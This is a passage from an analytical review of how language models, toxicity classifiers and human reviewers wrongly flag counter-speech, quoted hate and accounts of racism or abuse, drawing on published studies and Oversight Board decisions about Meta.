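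The two mistakes could still occur together without one causing the other, because some replies are hard to understand. A model may get both questions wrong because the writer objects only faintly or sarcastically.

The result also mostly concerns misinformation, because nine tenths of the replies respond to it. Among replies to hate, GPT-4 flagged 12.5 per cent of the misread ones and 6.9 per cent of the others. If the groups did not really differ, a gap at least this large would still occur 37 per cent of the time. The evidence of a difference was much stronger for GPT-3.5-instruct, which flagged 53 per cent of the misread replies to hate and 10 per cent of the others.

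A further difficulty is that the study seems to have divided the replies by something other than each model's own mistakes, perhaps by whether any of the three models had misread them. GPT-4's percentages correspond to 71 flags among 450 misread replies and 21 among 463 others, but GPT-4 misread only about 210 replies in the first task. The percentages for the two GPT-3.5 models also imply that about half of the replies were misread, although GPT-3.5-turbo misread only 8 per cent in the first task. If the replies were divided this way, the comparison mainly shows that a reply which confuses one model tends to confuse the others, and that fits the idea that some texts are hard at least as well.

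The differences between models don't suggest a simple causal link between misreading a reply and flagging it either. GPT-4 misread almost three times as many replies to hate as GPT-3.5-turbo but flagged slightly fewer as hateful. It misread 18 and flagged eight, so it must have classified at least ten as harmless after wrongly saying that they used hateful language.

A better test for a causal link is to improve how a model handles the distinction and see whether it flags fewer replies. The team's prompting experiments come close to this.

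### Differences by group and with quotation marks

GPT-4 flagged 12.2 per cent of replies to hate against Jews, 9.1 per cent for people of colour and 4.8 per cent for Muslims. The rates for LGBT+ people, women, migrants and disabled people were between 0 and 2.2 per cent. These figures must come from a larger set than the 90 replies, since the rate for migrants was 0.8 per cent and one reply in 90 is 1.1 per cent.

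Some of the groups are probably small. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo both flagged 9.09 per cent of replies in the group for people of colour, the rate that one flag in eleven replies would give. The study reports no significance tests for the differences between groups, so only the high rate for Jews, which both models share, deserves much weight.

A model that readily flags anything hostile about a group will catch more hate against it, but also flag more of the replies. GPT-3.5-turbo caught 98 per cent of the hateful statements about Jews and wrongly flagged 14 per cent of the replies. For migrants, it flagged only 0.4 per cent of the replies defending them, but caught just 54 per cent of the hate. The trade-off varies by group. For disabled people, the model caught 96 per cent of the hate and flagged only 4 per cent of the replies.

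The 2024 audit by Hartmann and colleagues found a more extreme version of this in commercial services. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jews, although 200 of the 400 were harmless.

Replies with quotation marks had higher error rates in every comparison. Among replies to hate, GPT-4 flagged 28.6 per cent of those with quotation marks (two of seven) and 7.2 per cent of those without. The study gives a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, but this is unreliable with such small numbers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the rates were 28.6 and 9.9 per cent, with a p-value of 0.13.

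The evidence is somewhat better for misinformation, where 20 replies contained quotation marks. GPT-4 flagged five of these (25 per cent), compared with 9.8 per cent of the rest. GPT-3.5-turbo flagged 45 per cent of the replies with quotation marks and 21.8 per cent of the rest. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference for GPT-3.5-instruct was not.

Gligorić and colleagues suggest that writers quote word for word when the language is especially severe, to distance themselves from it. If so, the severity of the quoted words raises the error rate, and the quotation marks aren't enough to offset this, though they should help a classifier by showing that the words belong to someone else. This would also help explain the very high error rates on HateCheck's quotations.

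### Explaining the distinction in the prompt

The team then tried to reduce the errors by changing the prompt. One version added five labelled examples. Three were hateful, including "gay people are a burden to our society", and two were replies that repeated such a claim to condemn it. Another version contained no examples but explained that a text is hateful only if it uses hateful language rather than just mentioning it, and that a text quoting hate to argue against it is harmless.

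The fullest version combined the explanation with the examples and told the model to reason step by step. In the examples, the reasoning first established whether the hateful language was used or mentioned, then gave the label. The table shows GPT-4's results as percentages.

| Instructions | Replies to hate wrongly flagged | Hate caught | Replies to misinformation wrongly flagged | Misinformation caught |
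|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 8.9 | 80.0 | 10.2 | 92.0 |
| With examples | 5.0 | 79.8 | 5.3 | 86.1 |
| With explanation | 5.4 | 79.8 | 7.3 | 89.6 |
| With both, and reasoning first | 1.6 | 77.6 | 4.2 | 89.6 |

The fullest prompt reduced false positives on replies to hate by 82.61 per cent, while the share of hate that GPT-4 caught fell by 2.4 percentage points. The study gives no margins of error, and the counts are probably small, since a fall from 23 false positives to four would give that reduction. The prompt as printed also ends with the answer "not hateful" for the text that the model is supposed to judge. This is presumably a misprint, because a model given that answer would be unlikely to flag 77.6 per cent of the hate.

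Explaining use and mention reduced the errors, which supports the causal argument to some extent. But the prompt also included an explicit statement that counter-speech is not hateful. GPT-4 may already have interpreted the replies correctly and lacked only the rule for labeling them, though the difference hardly matters for a website.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common counter-speech is. Suppose a website receives 1,000 hateful posts and 1,000 replies like these. With the fullest prompt, the model would wrongly flag about 73 fewer replies than with the original prompt, but miss about 24 more hateful posts. If there were only 20 replies, it would wrongly flag one or two fewer and still miss 24 more hateful posts. The trade would then be worthwhile only if the website's owner considered wrongly removing a denunciation much worse than missing a hateful post.

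The drop in detection was also much larger with GPT-3.5-turbo. The fullest prompt cut the model's false positives on replies to misinformation by 73 per cent, but the share of misinformation it caught fell from about 86 to 63 per cent. A website that uses the prompt with another model therefore needs to check how much harmful material that model misses.

A more detailed definition of hate speech is not an adequate substitute. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* tested definitions at different levels of detail, and the effect on accuracy varied by model. Some of the definitions made an exception for attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions, but not for quotation.

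The remedy is also available only for systems that accept instructions. Perspective takes only a text and returns only a score, so a website can't instruct it to distinguish use from mention. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) makes the same point about current moderation systems, based on tests of eight of them on 300 posts that contain slurs. Some of the posts use a slur as an insult and others reclaim it, as when members of a group use it about themselves with pride. Only systems that take their policy from the prompt responded to new definitions, and the definitions changed their stated reasons more than their decisions.

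That suggests a good definition may not solve the problem, though reclaimed slurs are probably a harder case than counter-speech. The text usually shows whether a writer rejects the words they quote, but it may not reveal who is speaking, which often determines whether a slur is reclaimed.

The prompt might also do little for victim testimony, because its explanation and examples concern only people who argue against a hateful claim.

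### Abuse disguised as counter-speech

Gligorić and colleagues raise an objection to their own remedy. If a classifier lets counter-speech through, abusers can present their attacks as counter-speech. For example, someone could send a woman a "rebuttal" that repeats every insult about her. Sincere counter-speech can also turn into harassment, since people tend to challenge those whose politics they dislike.

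The experiments don't show how serious this problem would be. GPT-4 caught slightly less hate with the new prompt, but the people who wrote the hateful statements had expressed their hate openly and had no reason to disguise it. People who knew how the classifier worked might get much more hate past it.

However, the prompt exempts texts that mention hate in order to oppose it, not all quotation. "My neighbour says Muslims are scum, and he's right" attributes the insult to someone else but agrees with it, so a model that follows the instructions should still flag it. A rule that ignored everything inside quotation marks would be far easier to exploit.

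Some disguised abuse would get through even if the model interpreted every word correctly. "Nobody here thinks Muslims are scum" could be sincere, or it could be a taunt posted under a Muslim family's wedding photograph. A classifier given only the sentence can't distinguish the two, so the platform needs the surrounding thread, the sender's history and complaints from the person targeted.

Flagging all quoted hate would stop some of these taunts, but it would also flag everyone who quotes hate in good faith. It would do little to stop a determined abuser, who can misspell the insult or hint at it. The objection is therefore a good reason to test the prompt on hostile quotations before relying on it and to have people review complaints, but a much weaker reason to keep flagging sincere counter-speech. A useful test would have writers condemn, endorse, sarcastically repeat and simply report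 the same insults.

### Newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, and later models are far better at most language tasks. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) gives results for three newer models: OpenAI's o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model. The team used HateCheck sentences translated and adapted for Southeast Asian languages. Native speakers checked them, and the team kept only those that all three annotators labelled as intended. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages of harmless sentences correctly passed in seven of the languages: Tagalog, Thai, Vietnamese, Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore.

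| Model | Quotes hate to denounce it | Refers to hate to denounce it | Negates hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 12 to 39 | 17 to 57 | 86 to 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1 to 19 | 10 to 40 | 38 to 85 |
| DeepSeek | 10 to 58 | 40 to 86 | 87 to 100 |

These models did about as badly on quotation as the older ones had on the original tests. Lack of fluency in the languages can't be the main reason. Singlish is close to standard English, and o3-mini caught at least 98 per cent of the Singlish sentences in nearly every hateful test, but it passed only 12 per cent of the denunciations that quote hate. It also handled negation well in all seven languages. DeepSeek did better on denunciations partly because it flagged less in general. In Tagalog, for example, it passed 55 per cent of the denunciations that quote hate, but missed 43 per cent of the sentences expressing hatred or disgust for a group.

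o3-mini is a model that reasons before it answers, so step-by-step reasoning does not remove the error on its own. The prompt defined hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group and asked only for a label, without mentioning quotation. The results therefore show that these models did not make an exception for counter-speech unprompted. They don't show how the models would have done with the instructions that helped GPT-4.

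Ng and colleagues also fine-tuned nine smaller open models on ordinary hate speech datasets. This raised their scores on denunciations in several languages, but many still classified fewer than half correctly. The team suggests that the training data contained too little counter-speech and recommends adding carefully chosen examples.

All three commercial models date from December 2024 or January 2025, so the results don't establish how the frontier models of late 2026 behave. The perfect score that Yadav and Bhardwaj report for a frontier model on their Hinglish test is encouraging but weak evidence, because the model had helped write the test and had seen its design. They call the score an optimistic upper limit and expect language models to make mistakes on counter-speech again with simpler prompts and messier text.

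Even this model's classifications were uncertain for three of the 40 sentence patterns. Two of them report that somebody used a slur against a woman but don't condemn it.

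## Reports of racism flagged on a neighbourhood platform

Accounts of abuse often contain no phrase like "stop calling" to show that the writer rejects the abuse. In *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online*, Lee, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) investigated how a neighbourhood-based social media platform might suppress such accounts. Gligorić also led the study of counter-speech and the use-mention distinction.

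The team found that moderation algorithms and human users both disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being the target of racism. It then tested how witnessing this flagging affects Black Americans, and whether different platform guidelines would make people less inclined to silence such posts.

### The posts and the five algorithms

The posts came from the platform itself, so they are accounts people chose to share with their neighbours, in their own words. Lee's (2023) Stanford dissertation, *Won't you be my neighbor?*, preceded the paper and describes the same line of research. Lee had access to millions of posts and compared accounts of racial discrimination in the neighbourhood with "negative race-neutral" accounts, which describe bad experiences unrelated to race (a stolen parcel, say, or a reckless driver).

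Comparing complaints about racism with other complaints is much better than comparing them with ordinary posts, such as recommendations for a plumber. Complaints are gloomier and angrier than ordinary posts, so a toxicity classifier might well score them higher regardless of topic. If it flags complaints about racism more often than other complaints that are about equally negative, negativity alone can't be the reason.

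Lee and colleagues ran the posts through five widely used moderation algorithms from major online platforms, including the newest large language models of the time. All five disproportionately flagged the accounts of racism as toxic.

Their agreement is notable because moderation systems often disagree. Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent Detecting Hate Speech* describes a comparison of seven systems, including Perspective, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's moderation service. Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes gave them 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups, built from every possible combination of the same components. The systems judged the same sentences inconsistently, with especially large differences between demographic groups. A platform that changes its model may therefore change which groups it protects. But if five systems all flag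 accounts of racism too readily, switching between them is unlikely to solve that problem.

Some flags may be correct even when the rate of flagging is higher, because someone can describe a racist encounter and also threaten the neighbour responsible. However, a plain account of discrimination isn't toxic by Jigsaw's published definition.

### Testimony without slurs or quotation marks

When testimony quotes abuse, a classifier can mistake the quoted words for the writer's own, as it can with counter-speech. But "the guard followed me round the shop again" contains no abusive words. If a classifier flags that sentence, or a longer post like it, the distinction between use and mention doesn't explain why.

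A filter that looks mainly for slurs would leave most accounts of racism alone, except those in which the victim spells out the slur, but it would also miss a great deal of racism. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) audited such a filter, AutoMod, on the live-streaming platform Twitch. Up to 94 per cent of the hateful messages in some datasets got past AutoMod, but it removed all of them once the researchers added slurs.

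Classifiers trained on labelled examples can react to features that accounts of racism often share with hateful posts. Such an account usually names a racial group and describes somebody behaving badly. It may also contain the word "racist", which people use both to describe events and to insult each other. A classifier that has seen the word mostly in quarrels will probably treat it as a sign of a quarrel.

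Comparing accounts of racism with other complaints doesn't separate these possible causes. The accounts may draw more flags because they name a race, because they accuse someone of racism, because more of them repeat an insult, or because the events are more frightening than a parcel theft. Short invented posts that differ in one respect at a time, like those in HateCheck, could help to tell these apart:

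| Post | What it contains |
|---|---|
| "A neighbour shouted at me about my bins." | A bad experience |
| "I'm Black, and a neighbour shouted at me about my bins." | The same experience and the writer's race |
| "A neighbour shouted at me about my bins because I'm Black." | An accusation of racism |
| "A neighbour shouted at me to go back where I came from." | Racism, with no word for race and no quotation marks |
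| "A neighbour shouted 'Go back where you came from' at me." | The same event, with the words quoted |

If the score rose as soon as the writer mentioned being Black, the name of the group would be the likely cause. If it rose only with "because I'm Black", the classifier would be reacting to the accusation. If the last post scored higher than the one above it, that would suggest the quotation was the cause. The remedies also differ. Training on more harmless sentences that name groups might help in the first case, but it would do little for someone reporting that a neighbour told them to go back where they came from.

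### How much does naming a group explain?

The HateCheck results showed that naming a group can raise a score. *Lost in Moderation* by Hartmann and colleagues cites earlier work on the wrongful removal of posts about disability.

*Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) measures how much more often moderation services flag harmless text about a group than harmless text that isn't about any group. The audit covered Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard and services from Google and Anthropic, using seven datasets and nine identity groups. The services wrongly flagged identity-related speech more often than other speech. This fits the idea that mentioning race contributes to the flags on testimony, although text about a group is a much wider category than accounts of discrimination.

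A more recent audit gives larger figures but is harder to interpret. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters and three guardrails on 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers use to train language models. The filters were of the kind developers use to clean training data, and the guardrails were models that check what goes into or comes out of a language model in use. Two of the filters were word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual terms, and the other two were trained classifiers, Dolma and HateBERT.

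The next table gives the percentage of sentences that each of four systems flagged. It covers only sentences that at least one of the filters had already flagged, so the rates are far higher than they would be for ordinary web text.

| | Mentions cisgender people | Mentions transgender people |
|---|---|---|
| List of sexual terms | 48.5 | 76.8 |
| Llama Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 |
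| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 |

The gap is widest for Central Americans. Llama Guard flagged 95.9 per cent of the sentences that mention them, compared with 26.2 per cent for other regions.

The list of sexual terms flagged 99.3 per cent of the sentences mentioning "Central American", so nearly all of them must have contained a sexual term, and many may have come from pornographic pages. This means the words "Central American" may not be enough on their own to make Llama Guard flag a sentence. Dolma flagged only 8.1 per cent of these sentences, and HateBERT 0.4 per cent, so trained classifiers don't always react strongly to the name of a group. Some of the gaps between groups reflect the kinds of text in which their names appear on the web.

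That is still a problem for the people concerned if a model uses the name as a shortcut. But researchers would have to hold the rest of the sentence constant to show that it does.

Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students judge 500 of the sentences. The students would have kept 88.5 per cent of those that a filter flagged and 91.3 per cent of those that a guardrail flagged. One flagged sentence that they would have kept comes from a description of how badly audiences in the early 1970s received a Black woman who sang about sex. It contains a crude comparison, but it is about other people's prejudice.

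These percentages don't mean that nine tenths of all flags are wrong, because the team deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and difficult sentences produce more mistakes. The panel was also very small, with only two students who had joined the research team. Their agreement, after allowing for chance, was moderate (a kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### When people flag the same posts

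Human users in the study by Lee and colleagues, like the algorithms, disproportionately flagged accounts of racism for removal, so a better classifier may not solve the problem. If readers object to these accounts, a classifier that flags them may be accurately reproducing the judgments in its training labels.

People might flag an account of racism even if they don't dispute any of it. Some may find it upsetting, or feel that the writer is accusing the whole neighbourhood. Others may think it doesn't belong on a page for lost pets and street repairs. Platform rules can encourage either reaction. In a filing with the state of California, Nextdoor, a large neighbourhood platform, lists five main guidelines. One forbids discrimination, but others include "Be respectful to your neighbors" and an instruction to discuss important topics "in the right place". A reader who dislikes a post about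 racism can cite either of these last two in good faith.

BuzzFeed News' *Nextdoor Says It Supports Black Lives Matter* describes a post that Deleana Seymour, a consultant in Oakland, addressed to "racists on Nextdoor" who had made charged comments about protests. Within hours, volunteers who help moderate the site flagged it under a rule about keeping conversations "civil and respectful", and Seymour said that the platform suspended her for 48 hours. The post was a mocking rebuke, so the rule did at least apply to its tone. Readers who take any mention of racism as an attack on the neighbours can also find an account of being followed round a shop uncivil, even though it contains no rebuke.

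Readers may also report a post because of who wrote it. *Who Gets Flagged?*, an experiment on how people report social media posts, starts from the expectation that users will report women and ethnic minorities more often, because names and profile photographs prompt stereotypes. A classifier that receives only text isn't given the photograph, but it could still pick up such a bias if its developers trained it on past reports and the people reported most often write in a recognisable way or about particular subjects.

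Knowing who the writer is can also make readers more lenient. In an experiment described by the University of Washington's Allen School (2019), paid annotators called 55 per cent of a set of tweets offensive when they saw only the text, and 44 per cent when they were also told the writers' dialect and race. When asked whether the tweets offended them personally, they said yes for 33 per cent. The tweets were the same each time, so a classifier trained on these answers would learn a different standard depending on what annotators were asked and what they were told about the writers.

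A classifier can also greatly magnify differences in how readers react to posts. Suppose 30 per cent of annotators would object to a typical account of racism and 20 per cent would object to a typical account of a stolen parcel. A classifier trained to predict the share of annotators who object, like the one Wulczyn and colleagues built for Wikipedia, should give these posts scores of 0.3 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.25, it would flag every typical account of racism and no typical account of a stolen parcel. Real posts vary, so the result would be less extreme, but moderate unease among annotators could still lead to a large gap in removals. The scores would also look accurate when checked against more labels from the same annotators.

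It matters whose unease the labels record. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) combines judgements from 16,221 US raters with a simulation of moderation to examine how the make-up of the rater pool affects what different communities encounter online. It concludes that when groups have different standards for removal, those differences shape the outcome whatever algorithm or institution processes the judgements. Recruiting more representative annotators would therefore change what a classifier learns, but whether it would protect testimony depends on how the added annotators judge testimony.

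This does not prove that the five algorithms learned their behaviour from people like the platform's users. The people who labelled the training data were not the neighbours who flagged the posts, and language models learn from far more than toxicity labels. Neighbours might flag an account of racism because it makes the neighbourhood look bad, while a classifier might flag it for the words "Black" and "threatened". Researchers could test the link directly by having annotators label the same posts under two sets of instructions, training a classifier on each set of labels, and checking whether the gap in flagging between accounts of racism and other complaints shrinks.

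### What a removal does to people who see it

In a follow-up experiment, Lee and colleagues found that seeing such posts suppressed worsened how Black Americans viewed the community and their own place in it, even though they had not written the posts. Lee also reports in the dissertation that third parties felt more alienated from both the community and the platform hosting it.

When a platform weighs one wrongly removed post against one missed hateful post, it should also consider the effect on people who notice the removal. If forty people read a post describing racism before it is removed, some may conclude that posts about their own experiences would be unwelcome, and error rates don't count the posts they then don't write.

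The size of this effect must depend on how visible the removal is. Many people see when a post disappears in the middle of a discussion, but they learn that a filter blocked a post before publication only if the writer tells them. The experiment is therefore most relevant to removals after publication, which are also the ones that readers' reports tend to cause.

The replies that stay up may also influence onlookers. In *Observers of social media discussions about racial discrimination condemn denial*, Sanchez, Harrington and colleagues (2024) studied people who read online exchanges about experiences of racism. These observers condemned replies that denied the racism, but they also adopted the denial to some degree. A polite denial breaks no rule about respect and contains little that a toxicity classifier would flag. Moderation that removes angry answers to the denial but leaves the denial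 up could therefore affect what readers believe about the original account.

### Changing the guidelines

Lee and colleagues tested a remedy that acts on people by reframing the platform's guidelines. This reduced silencing behaviour among participants across the political spectrum. The new wording apparently persuaded more than those who already sympathised, and at least some people who flag these accounts seem open to a different view of what the rules are for. The dissertation proposed an "empathy intervention", which suggests that the aim was to draw readers' attention to the person describing the experience.

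A platform can reword its guidelines quite cheaply, but most users rarely read them. The new wording would probably work best if the platform showed it when someone presses the report button and also gave it to volunteer moderators. The platform would also have to check that people still reported real abuse, since a reminder to be understanding could make them more reluctant to report anything.

A platform needs both a better classifier and new guidelines for users if classifier errors and users' reports are each causing wrongful removals. Suppose a classifier wrongly removes 10 per cent of accounts of racism, and moderators wrongly remove 10 per cent of the rest after users report them. Together they remove 19 per cent. Eliminating only one of these sources of error would reduce the total to 10 per cent. If the platform later trains a new model on its past removals, the users' mistakes will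 affect that model too.

Changing only the model is also unlikely to help if its makers judge it by labels that mark accounts of racism as toxic. The labels need to change first, and the guideline experiment suggests that rewriting the annotators' instructions is one way to change them. The form that Stranisci and colleagues used could serve as a template. Annotators used it to say whether they would remove the text and what harm could follow from keeping or removing it. Most toxicity forms have no question about the harm of removal. Including one may partly explain why the students were willing to keep flagged sentences, though the team didn't test a conventional form for comparison.

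If a website uses a language model that takes its policy from the prompt, the prompt could simply state that users may describe racism they have experienced. The prompt that helped GPT-4 with counter-speech made a similar exception for people who argue against hate. Chance and Chang's audit of reclaimed slurs gives some reason for caution. No system reliably agreed with the communities concerned, and all of them did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. Chance and Chang argue that such cases need judgement about context that definitions in a prompt can't supply. A first-person account of racism is usually easier to recognise than a reclaimed slur, but an account written the way its author talks to friends could include reclaimed slurs.

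An exception for testimony also needs limits. On a neighbourhood platform, the accused person may live nearby, and readers may recognise them even if the post doesn't name them. Because the accusation could be mistaken or malicious, there is reason to have rules about identifying private individuals, which would apply equally to an accusation of theft. A toxicity score can't establish whether the accusation is true.

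The exception would also have to cover people who describe racism against someone else. *I'm So Sick and Tired of This* (Yang, Tagore and Foucault Welles, 2025) examines how online accounts of racism differ with the writer's role and the situation. A policy that protects only "your own experiences" might not cover a father who describes a teacher's racist remark to his daughter. The same applies to accounts of other kinds of abuse, including the domestic violence described in a post that Meta removed from Instagram.

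## Posts condemning abuse that Meta removed

On the neighbourhood platform, algorithms and ordinary readers were both too quick to flag posts describing racism. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has long paid reviewers to check posts that its classifiers flag, and people whose posts it removes can appeal. Reviewers should notice when a classifier has mistaken a condemnation of abuse for the abuse itself, but the Oversight Board has published detailed accounts of cases in which they missed the mistake.

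The Oversight Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about individual posts. Meta pays for it through a trust, and has committed $150 million to that trust over three years (Meta, 2022). A five-member panel prepares each full decision, and a majority of the Board must approve it. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on the post. It must also respond to recommendations about its rules and procedures, but it can reject them.

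The Board chooses which appeals to hear and looks for cases that raise wider problems, so its decisions can't show how often Meta makes a particular mistake. If a classifier flags a post condemning abuse and a reviewer clears it, the person who posted it has nothing to appeal. The decisions do show the steps between a flag and a removal, which outsiders rarely see.

### The title of an artwork

In August 2021, an Indigenous North American artist posted a picture on Facebook of a wampum belt, a traditional work in which woven shells form images that record stories and agreements. The belt, titled "Kill the Indian / Save the Man", was about Kamloops in Canada, where a First Nation had announced finding unmarked graves at a former residential school for Indigenous children. The phrase comes from Richard Henry Pratt, the army officer who founded the first federal Indian boarding school in the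 United States. The artist explained the images and wrote that the only purpose was to raise awareness of what had happened.

According to the Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* decision, two classifiers picked out the post, which nobody had reported. One analysed the content and predicted with limited confidence that it broke the rules. The other used contextual signals to predict that many people would see it, and Meta's system then sent it to a human reviewer. In effect, Meta used a lower threshold for reviewing a post likely to spread. This is a sensible way to catch hate before it reaches a large audience, but the Board noted that it also puts powerful art against hate at greater risk.

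A reviewer in the Asia-Pacific region removed the post. The artist appealed, and a second reviewer in the same region also judged it to be hate speech. When the Board selected the case, Meta called the removal an "enforcement error" and restored the post. Meta did not tell the artist until a month later, two days after the Board had asked to see its message to the artist.

Meta's hate speech policy already allowed people to repeat someone else's hate speech to condemn it or raise awareness, as long as they made their intention clear. Meta told the Board that a reviewer wouldn't have needed to know the history of the phrase, because the artist had stated the purpose of the post. Meta could not explain why two reviewers had missed this, since reviewers don't record their reasons.

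The Board suspected that Meta's guidance was partly to blame. It told reviewers to lean towards removing hate speech if the author's intention was unclear, and warned that even a clear statement of intent would not always be enough. The second reviewer also did not know that the artist had contested the first decision, because Meta withheld this information to avoid biasing reviewers. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the information meant that nothing prompted the second reviewer to examine the post more carefully than the first.

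### An answer to Ye

In January 2023, an Instagram user in Turkey posted a video that includes part of an interview in which Ye, the rapper formerly known as Kanye West, says he likes Hitler and denies that Hitler killed six million Jews. The video then cuts to a man, apparently a television reporter, who expresses outrage and describes how members of his family died in the Holocaust. The Turkish caption means "TV reporter responds to Kanye West".

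Meta removed the post under its rules against hate speech, which cover Holocaust denial, and its rules against praising people such as Hitler. Both sets of rules make exceptions for condemnation. After the Board raised the case, Meta restored the video and accepted that its second part clearly condemned the first.

The Oversight Board's *Responding to antisemitism* is a summary decision, a short form that the Board uses when Meta has already admitted its mistake. It contains no information on whether a classifier or a user flagged the video, or on how many people reviewed it. The case is therefore good evidence that Meta removed counter-speech, but it doesn't show which step failed. The order of the video may have mattered, because a person or program that judged only the first part would have found praise for Hitler and Holocaust denial with a neutral caption.

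### Seven reviews by two people

The Board's most detailed account of a failed review concerns an Instagram post from Sweden in November 2022. The post contained a recording of a woman describing, without graphic details, her life with a violent partner and how she had felt unable to talk to her family about it. She had agreed to its publication, and the user who posted it had altered the woman's voice.

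The caption said that people blame victims and don't understand how hard it is to leave a violent partner. It gave a helpline number, listed support organisations and mentioned the International Day for the Elimination of Violence against Women. It also contained the sentence "men murder, rape and abuse women mentally and physically - all the time, every day". About 10,000 people viewed the post, and none reported it.

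According to the Oversight Board's *Violence against women* (2023), a classifier flagged the post as possible hate speech on the day it appeared. Because of a bug, the classifier created two review jobs instead of one. Both went to the same two reviewers, who each decided twice that the post broke the rules. Meta removed the post and gave the account a "strike", which can lead to penalties as strikes accumulate.

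The user appealed the same day, and one of the two reviewers upheld the removal. About an hour after the user first published the post, it also entered Meta's High Impact False Positive Override (HIPO) channel, which Meta built to find posts it has wrongly removed. HIPO sent the post back to the same two reviewers, and each confirmed their earlier decision. By Meta's own later account, all seven reviews up to that point were wrong.

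The Oversight Board had not understood this at first. Its original case notice, reprinted in the Board's *Public Comment Appendix for 2023-002-IG-UA*, mentioned a third reviewer on appeal and "two more moderators" after that. Readers would have concluded that five people had independently found the post hateful.

A second reviewer may notice what the first one missed. Suppose one reviewer in three would misjudge a certain post. The chance that two reviewers picked at random would both get it wrong is one in nine, and for seven reviewers it is about one in 2,200. If Meta instead asks the same two people repeatedly, the chance of a unanimous mistake stays close to one in nine, because few people change their minds about a post within an hour or so.

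This calculation assumes that reviewers would have made different mistakes, which is doubtful here because Meta's rules pushed them all towards the same answer.

### Qualified and unqualified statements

Meta thought the sentence beginning "men murder, rape and abuse women" had probably caused the removal. Its hate speech policy treated men, like women, as a protected group and banned "unqualified behavioral statements" that described such a group as violent or sexual criminals. Under Meta's internal guidelines, an unqualified statement explicitly attributes a behaviour to all or most members of a group, while a qualified one uses statistics, refers to particular people or describes direct experience.

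"All men are rapists" is unqualified, and "my husband raped me" is qualified. "Men rape women" is harder to place, because no word such as "all" or "some" shows how many men the writer means. People often use such sentences without meaning most of a group. "Mosquitoes spread malaria" is true, for example, although most mosquitoes don't. But Meta told reviewers to remove a statement about a protected group if its author hadn't made clear whether it was qualified. The Board noted that Meta banned "Men kill women" without further explanation, although most people who kill women are men.

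After the Board selected the case, Meta decided that the sentence was qualified after all. It cited the helplines, the international day, the woman's account of her experience, the description of violence as a social problem, and the user's clear intention to raise awareness.

The two reviewers could hardly have reasoned this way. When the Board asked which guidance would have led them to the right answer, Meta pointed to confidential material about other matters. Meta also acknowledged that its policies generally didn't let reviewers consider intent, because guessing at intent would make enforcement subjective and uneven. It still said it would expect reviewers to understand that the post was acceptable. The Board concluded that the guidance made it "virtually impossible" for them to reach the right decision.

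The exception that should have protected the wampum belt did not cover the Swedish post, because it applied only to people who repeat someone else's hate speech and the post repeated none. Rules that allow quotation can therefore still fail to protect people who describe violence in their own words. The prompt that helped GPT-4 with counter-speech had a similar gap.

Some Board members disagreed that Meta had made a mistake. They considered the sentence plainly unqualified and thought the post broke the rules. The majority's reading seems to fit the post better, since most of it reassures victims, but the disagreement suggests that two other reviewers might well have removed it too.

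The case is also weaker evidence about testimony than it first appears, because the problem was a sentence in the campaigner's caption. Nothing in the decision suggests that the classifier reacted to the woman's story, which Meta removed along with the caption. Carolina Are, a researcher at Northumbria University, told the Board in a public comment that Instagram had removed posts in which participants in forthcoming studies described surviving sexual assault. Her comment is more directly relevant, but it gives no numbers and doesn't describe the wording of the posts.

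### The Board's recommendations

The Board made four recommendations. Meta's *First Bundled Case About Violence Against Women* (2023) gives the company's replies as of September 2023.

| The Board's recommendation | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| State in the public hate speech policy that people may condemn gender-based violence and raise awareness of it | "In part": Meta already allows this and will consider stating it more clearly |
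| Revise the guidance for reviewers, especially on qualified statements | "In part": Meta is exploring changes |
| Study how the choice of reviewer affects the accuracy of second reviews | "In full": Meta already monitors this and uses different reviewers where it can |
| Explain the penalties for strikes on Instagram | "In part": Meta will make its explanation clearer |

Meta's first reply left the main difficulty unresolved. Meta said it would still remove a post condemning gender-based violence if the post also contained a direct attack on a protected group. Two reviewers had removed the Swedish post for that reason, so whether such posts stay up depends on what counts as an attack. The second recommendation addressed this question, and Meta promised only to explore it.

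Meta's reply on second reviews was its least satisfactory. The Board wanted Meta to publish a decision, informed by research on accuracy, on whether to change its procedure for them. Meta replied that appeals already went to different reviewers by default, except when it was short of capacity, and declared the recommendation complete. It published no research with the reply and did not explain why this default had failed for the Swedish post, both on appeal and in HIPO.

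HIPO does correct some mistakes. Meta (2023) reported a "multifold increase" in the number of removals that HIPO reversed, after experiments in ten languages with a new way of allocating reviewers' time. Meta gave no starting figure, so the increase could be from a very low level. The Board's cases are not evidence that human review never corrects a classifier, because the Board decides appeals from people whose posts were still down.

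### The self-described man-hater

While the Board was considering the first Swedish post, the same user appealed against the removal of another, a video that had been viewed about 150,000 times. In it, a woman who calls herself a man-hater says that she doesn't hate all men. She says that to her, being a man-hater means talking about violence against women and condemning it, and that the hatred comes from fear. She compares it to the way people are wary of all snakes because some are venomous, even though many are harmless. The caption asks men who are allies to help.

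Meta removed the video after users reported it, so the case involves no known classifier error. The people judging it also disagreed much more than they did over the first case. Meta admitted its mistake over the recording but defended removing the video even after the Board took up the case.

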